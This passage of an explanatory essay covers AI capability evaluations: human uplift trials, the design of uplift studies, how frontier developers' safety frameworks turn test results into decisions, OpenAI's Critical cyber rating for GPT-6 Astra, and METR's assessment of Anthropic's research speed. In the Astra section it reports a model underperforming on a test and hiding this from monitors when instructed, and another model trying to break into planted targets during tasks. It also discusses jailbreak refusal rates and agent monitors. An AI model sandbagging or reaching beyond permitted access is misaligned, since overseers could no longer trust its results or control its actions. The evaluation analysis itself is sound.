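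Testers can close some of the gap by writing more realistic tests. In *LABBench2* (2026), models had to write their own answers and find information in files or papers, and their accuracy was 26–46% lower than on the original version of the test. In the unrelated *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents real laboratory records up to a decision point and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but a novice wouldn't know which hint to give.

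Testers can rerun these tests on each new model without recruiting anyone, and the results give a more cautious picture than the virology questions did. But these tests still can't show whether someone will contaminate a sample. The older tests still have some use. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in such tests no longer distinguish between models, but that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that experts consider most relevant to real risks.

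### Trials in hacking and AI research

AISI commissioned a similar trial for hacking, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of different skill levels attempted a series of hacking challenges. Half could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Access to the models made little significant difference to how many people completed a whole attack, and almost nobody in either group completed the harder attacks.

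On the easiest attack, novices with models were 18 percentage points more likely to finish than novices without them. For people with technical training, the difference was 5 points. The models helped novices most with the first questions, perhaps by giving them enough basic knowledge and motivation to continue. Half of the people with models had requests refused, which probably lowered the uplift, and an attacker with an unrestricted model wouldn't face those refusals.

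In hacking, however, uplift for novices is becoming a less useful measure. By December 2026, the two Astra models could take over a hardened simulated network without human help. Giving such an agent a target takes hardly any skill, so the agent's own success rate is a better measure of the danger than how well a person works with it. In biology, a person or a robot still has to do the laboratory work, so uplift remains the better measure.

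METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared people using two newer models, rather than people with and without AI. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

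This design measures how far people got, so it can detect differences that a pass-or-fail score would miss. It also suits the argument that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one, because it compares the two directly. But it can't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI, and the study was a pilot with a single task.

### What trials cost and what they leave out

A model's success rate can overstate or understate how much it helps people. A model might answer every question correctly but provide little uplift, because a search engine finds the same answers or because its users can't act on them. Another model might fail at every complete task but supply the one piece of knowledge a person was missing. Trials detect both cases because they compare people who use the model with people who don't.

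Time and expertise are bigger obstacles than money to running trials like Active Site's. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for a leading virology test and $2.9 million for a set of biology questions. But it took four people more than a year, and few teams have the experience to run such a trial. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, and the results appeared about six months after it ended.

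A trial may also underestimate what a determined attacker could do. Active Site's volunteers worked four hours a day and weren't allowed to study at home. An attacker might practise for a year, and other companies might build tools that make the model easier to use. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. But the trial was easier than reality in other ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous process.

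Trials also don't remove the need for stand-ins. The participants made a harmless virus, so anyone who applies the result to a dangerous one has to assume that the two are about equally difficult to make and that models help equally with both. Newer tests without human participants also use stand-ins. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which GPT-6.2 Astra planned changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. Both the organisms and the laboratory were stand-ins.

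Novices are not the only possible threat, since an expert might need help with just one difficult step. METR considers trials with experts necessary but much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and there is no established procedure against which to judge new research.

### Proposals for standard uplift studies

Companies measure uplift in different ways, so it's hard to compare their results. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a standard design with at least three conditions: people alone with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. The uplift ratio is

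U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people alone).

Suppose people alone succeed 10% of the time, the model alone 60% and people with the model 40%. People succeed four times as often with the model (U = 4), but they would do even better if they copied its answers. A study that didn't test the model alone would not show this, and would underestimate an attacker who trusted the model more than the participants did.

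The ratio can be misleading when few people succeed unaided. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% gives a U of 5, while a rise from 20% to 60% gives a U of only 3, though it adds 100 times as many successes. If nobody succeeds unaided, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a sign that the model has given people a completely new ability. But even if none of 76 people succeed unaided, the true rate could be as high as about 4%. If 5 of 77 people with the model then succeeded, the true ratio could be less than 2. Researchers should report the difference between the rates, and the uncertainty in both, alongside the ratio.

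Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, for example a fivefold uplift (U = 5). If 6.6% of people succeed unaided, as in the Active Site trial, detecting a fivefold uplift with that reliability takes roughly 120 participants, and detecting a doubling takes about 1,100. By this standard, Active Site's 153 participants were enough to look for a fivefold uplift but far too few to look for a doubling, so whether the trial was large enough depends on whether a doubling would be dangerous.

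They also want researchers to register their plans in advance and to stop treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. Researchers should state the largest uplift they would accept and test whether the true value is below it. The Active Site result would pass this test if the largest acceptable uplift were 5 but fail if it were 2, because the main result and the combined analysis both have an upper bound of 2.62.

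Vaccaro and colleagues would check a safe stand-in for a dangerous task by rating tasks on several dimensions and measuring how well results on one safe task predict results on similar ones. They suggest that a stand-in should explain more than 25% of the variation in those results before anyone extends its findings further. That threshold is low, since it could leave up to three quarters of the variation unexplained. Nobody can directly check the last extrapolation either, from safe tasks to the dangerous one.

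Because trials are too slow for every release, they propose predicting uplift from a model's benchmark scores B:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ.

Researchers would estimate the coefficients β from past trials and run a new trial when the predicted uplift passed a preset limit. METR proposes something similar, with trials about twice a year and benchmark tests in between. The formula needs at least as many results as coefficients, so at that rate, fitting it with ten benchmarks and one result per trial would take five years. Testing several models in each trial would speed this up, and METR says that adding a model is easy once the participants are in place. The formula also assumes that each extra point on a benchmark adds the same amount of uplift, which Lewis disputes.

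Occasional trials are riskier for models whose parameters can be downloaded than for models that run only on the developer's own computers. If a trial finds a problem with a model of the second kind, the developer can still tighten its safeguards, but it can't recall parameters that people have already downloaded.

### From uplift to the number of attacks

Even an accurate uplift ratio doesn't measure harm. The expected number of successful attacks is roughly the number of people who try multiplied by each person's chance of success. If a model makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and also doubles the number of people who try, there will be 2.8 times as many successes. A trial measures only the change in the chance of success, because the researchers recruit the participants and pay them to keep trying. The help that novices got at the start of the hacking trial suggests that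 a change in the number of people who try could matter too.

The only estimates of how success on test tasks translates into harm in the world come from forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked what it would mean if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. The forecasters associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They may have expected the likelihood to rise by much less than fivefold because novices account for only part of the risk and an attacker has to do much more than the trial tested. These are informed guesses, and forecasters had already overestimated by a factor of five how many people with models would complete the original trial.

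## How frontier safety frameworks turn test results into decisions

The leading developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, which neither an uplift ratio nor a forecast determines. Their published safety frameworks list capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all describe their thresholds in words, so somebody has to judge whether a test score means that a model has reached one.

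### Three frameworks compared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

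OpenAI doesn't define "many" or "hardened" with a number. It sets score levels in advance for its automated tests, but a score above one of these indicates only that the model may have crossed the threshold, and experts then investigate further. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to require, and top management makes the final decision. This version of the framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

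Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber level if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company also runs "early warning" tests and sets their alert thresholds low enough to leave time to prepare before a model reaches a critical level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was still below the critical level, but began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

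Anthropic has changed its approach the most. Earlier versions of its policy tied each threshold to a fixed set of safeguards. One threshold from 2024 concerned a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) announced a restructured version 3.0 in February, and version 3.4 took effect in July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now centres on periodic Risk Reports, in which the company argues how much risk its models pose. It also sets rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report discusses whether AI has made the company's research twice as fast, a quantity that no test of individual tasks can measure.

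| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a threshold | Exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided | Adding harm on a severe scale by helping with cyber attacks | Significantly helping a person with basic training to make a biological weapon |
| Main evidence | Automated tests, then expert investigation | Early-warning tests, then further assessment | Risk Reports that combine tests, internal use and judgement |
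| Numerical cutoff | For automated tests only | For early-warning tests only | A factor of two in the discussion of research speed |
| Who judges | Top management, advised by an internal group | Internal governance bodies | Top management, with outside review of some reports |

Thresholds stated in words have an advantage over numerical ones, which can go out of date quickly. If OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat any model that solved 80% of a certain set of hacking challenges as Critical, it might have had to halt a model that had only memorized the solutions. But a company can decide what a word like "many" means after it has seen the results, when a strict reading might stop it from releasing the model. Alert levels set in advance are a sensible compromise because they oblige the company to investigate before it knows what it will find, though they don't settle whether the model is dangerous.

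### Easy tests and what happens when models pass them

Until recently, companies mostly used their tests to show that models were below the thresholds. Easy tests suit this purpose, because a model that fails even an easy test has given strong evidence that it lacks the capability.

Suppose a company gives a model a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones would pass an easy test. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to 3%, which is a strong argument for releasing it. If it passes, the chance rises only to 28%, which is very weak evidence of danger, but the company can no longer use the test to argue that the model is safe. As models improve, even harmless ones will nearly always pass. Once 95% of them do, the chance stays at 20% whatever the result, so the test no longer helps the company decide.

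A developer's assessment of its models' risk can change within months. On "capture-the-flag" hacking exercises, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. It released the first model that it treated as High in February 2026, and six months later it could no longer rule out the Critical level for the next one.

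Anthropic has had the same trouble with tests of AI research. On the LessWrong forum, wunan pointed out that all such tests in an Anthropic system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) were close to saturation. Benzinga (2026) reported that by August 2026 Anthropic had become less confident that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, because its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate.

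A company in this position can build harder tests, which takes months. It can also assume that the model has crossed the threshold and add the safeguards. Companies have often done this in biology, as OpenAI did when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in July 2025. The precaution is practical there because the safeguards are mainly filters that affect few ordinary users. It is much less attractive when the required response is to slow or stop research. That may be partly why Anthropic's argument about AI research now depends on other evidence, such as surveys of its own staff.

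Staff surveys are a poor replacement for a test because people are bad at estimating how much AI increases their output. In the system card that wunan discussed, heavy users of the model estimated how many times it had multiplied their output. The median answer was two, and the mean was above three. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

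Anthropic has also suggested that staff were about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research examines what this could mean. On the most straightforward reading, AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee, working without AI, could do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers a speed-up of that size very unlikely.

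METR (2026) raised similar doubts about Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The survey had too few participants and its questions were too coarse, and METR thought Anthropic's framing of the questions could have affected the answers. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do the whole job by itself.

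### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra is the best public example of a developer going from test results to safeguards, because the company published its reasoning in stages. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level, based on a few days of internal tests and the views of experts. It immediately paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring the model's reasoning whenever it was used as an agent, including in training.

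At this stage, OpenAI was acting because it could not rule out that Astra met the threshold. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra did meet it. The evidence described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows that this conclusion depended little on a success rate.

OpenAI was concerned that contamination had helped Astra get its perfect score on ExploitBench, so it also used the rebuilt version. This consists of 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens. But a score on 20 flaws is imprecise. If we treat them as a random sample, a result near 40% means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Even an exact rate couldn't show that Astra finds new flaws, because somebody else had already found the ones in the test.

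More importantly, while attacking the known flaws, Astra happened to discover two unknown ones and used them in an attack. Experts then directed it at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the user's computer when the browser opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. Each success shows that Astra can do something the first condition describes, though these results don't measure how often it succeeds.

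The first condition requires exploits in "many" critical systems, and the examples that OpenAI described involve a browser engine, a browser and an operating system. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading and treated the condition as met. That was reasonable, since these are among the most carefully defended programs in the world and billions of people use them. But the wording didn't require this reading, and another company that wanted to avoid the rating could have argued from the same results that these systems aren't "many".

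Three months later, AISI reported that both Astra models had taken over its hardened Zero Energy range, and said that this supported the Critical rating. The result bears mostly on the second condition, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, so it adds evidence that OpenAI's work on individual programs did not provide. The range had no active defenders, which limits what the result proves about well-run companies, but the rating requires only one of the two conditions. AISI's support is also stronger evidence than another internal test, because the institute built the network itself and has no product to sell.

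### From the rating to the safeguards

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after its first warning. The framework allowed this if the safeguards made the remaining risk small enough, a standard that is again set in words and requires judgement. The company limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to approved testers and defenders. It also trained the model to refuse more harmful requests and added monitors that can stop an agent in the middle of a task.

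Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, the retry formula gives an attacker a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other layers of defence, including classifiers that look for abuse across several conversations and bans for suspicious accounts. Still, the refusal rate overstates the model's safety against an attacker who can keep trying.

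OpenAI also had to consider harm that the model might cause without a malicious user. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to get into those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, though a model that recognized the trap would also avoid the targets.

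OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to underperform on a test and hide it, the model could do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI saw this only under such instructions, and Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall than its predecessor. The finding doesn't weaken the Critical rating, because a model can't fake a working attack by underperforming. But if OpenAI wants to use a failed test to show that a later model is below a threshold, it will need stronger evidence that the failure is real than finding nothing suspicious in the model's reasoning.

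### The 2025 criticism of company reports

The Astra rating was unusual because OpenAI explained which results had persuaded it. In 2025, critics argued that the results in reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly didn't support the reports' claims. They mainly complained that the companies rarely explained why a given score meant that a model was safe, or what score would have changed the companies' minds.

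OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth, but OpenAI still placed it just below the High level. OpenAI also argued that its models lacked dangerous hacking abilities because they didn't do well enough on professional hacking challenges. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of them without internet access, and OpenAI didn't say what score would have indicated danger. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests in biology and related fields, but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons and that Claude Opus 4 might be above it. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a less capable model can still be dangerous.

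The critics also thought that the companies had failed to draw out their models' full abilities. Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on part of METR's RE-Bench. METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6, although Anthropic warned that the two organisations' scores weren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, giving the model a single attempt at each task. When it recalculated the result with several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72.

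Some people defended the companies' high bar for danger by arguing that a model can match experts on the tests and still be of little use to someone building a weapon. The tests, they pointed out, don't require a model to keep track of a long project or learn as it goes. On this view, it also matters less if a company underestimates a model's score, because even the true score would be weak evidence. The novice trial in biology later gave this defence some support, since models with excellent scores on virology questions did not clearly help novices in the laboratory. But the defence is hard to reconcile with the companies' own conclusions. If the tests are such weak evidence, it's unclear how Anthropic could use them to decide that Opus 4 might be dangerous and that Sonnet 4 was not.

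In August 2026, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development because of its evaluations. That makes it harder to argue that better reports wouldn't matter much because test results seldom change what companies do, which was a fair suspicion in 2025. But the Hugging Face incident had just made the danger obvious, so we can't tell whether test results alone would have led to the delay.

The reports have also become longer and franker. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 edition, thezvi started out sceptical of the idea but found that nearly all of the report's 186 pages contained new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. But more disclosure doesn't by itself make an argument sound. METR, an outside organisation, objected to the February edition for essentially the same reason critics had objected in 2025, that the evidence didn't support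 the conclusion. This time, Anthropic had given METR enough material to make the case in detail.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR went further in the autumn of 2026, when it tried to measure how much faster AI research at Anthropic had become. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis but did not pay METR.

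According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the team worked from records and interviews, without testing the unreleased models itself, and learned when each model had become available to most employees. Those dates matter because a model can speed up research inside a company for months before the public hears of it, if it ever does.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lewis's objection to such indices therefore applies here too.

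METR also repeated the analysis with models from all developers and got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Most of the team concluded from all the evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

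METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Suppose this means 80% of the extra speed. If progress has doubled, it would be 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If progress has tripled, the same calculation gives 2.1. METR's estimates are therefore too uncertain to settle whether AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, which is the question Anthropic tried to answer in its Risk Report.

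Anthropic was uncertain about this too, although readers of the public report couldn't tell. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August Risk Report that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible, because a model can cross a warning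 threshold while other facts, such as its inability to do the most important parts of the work alone, keep the danger small.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This needn't conflict with METR's much lower figure. Suppose that 60% of a research project's time is spent on work by people and 40% on waiting for training runs. If AI makes the people 12 times as fast, the project takes 45% as long as before, so it goes 2.2 times as fast. If AI makes them only four times as fast, the project still goes 1.8 times as fast. The project's speed therefore depends much more on the share of time spent waiting than on the accuracy of the staff's estimates.

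Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where redactions had affected them. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable motive, especially if the danger is that AI research goes too fast. But Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The benchmark analysis survived the redactions, but it still depends on success at test tasks. Much of the other evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was holding research back, was redacted.

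Readers therefore have to trust METR, which disclosed several reasons for caution. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

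OpenAI has begun a similar arrangement. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first outside groups that will work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest and waiting periods before staff can move between the organisations. If this becomes normal practice, outsiders will have much better evidence than test scores, though each company will still decide whom to admit.

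### What governments ask of evaluations

Official documents now acknowledge that test scores are a weak basis for these decisions. The second *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. The report doesn't recommend a score at which governments should act.

The most detailed official requirements are in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which dates from July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must use methods that are at least state of the art to evaluate their most advanced models for four kinds of risk: cyber attacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They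 must consider what a model is inclined to do as well as what it can do.

Several requirements address problems that can make a success rate unreliable. Evaluations must be internally and externally valid, and reproducible by others. Testers must put at least as much effort into elicitation as the people who might realistically misuse the model, and must allow for the possibility that the model is underperforming on purpose. Independent outside evaluators must normally also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

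The code doesn't set a numerical threshold either. Each signatory has to define its own measurable levels of risk and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. That leaves the most important judgement with the company, but it addresses one of the 2025 critics' points, because the company has to give its reasons to the EU's AI Office even if it doesn't publish them.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices match the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The document covers how the company assesses risks, reports on models and consults outside experts. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for OpenAI's decisions, including internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. So when OpenAI rated Astra as Critical that summer, it was applying a threshold for action that the company, rather than a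 regulator, had set.
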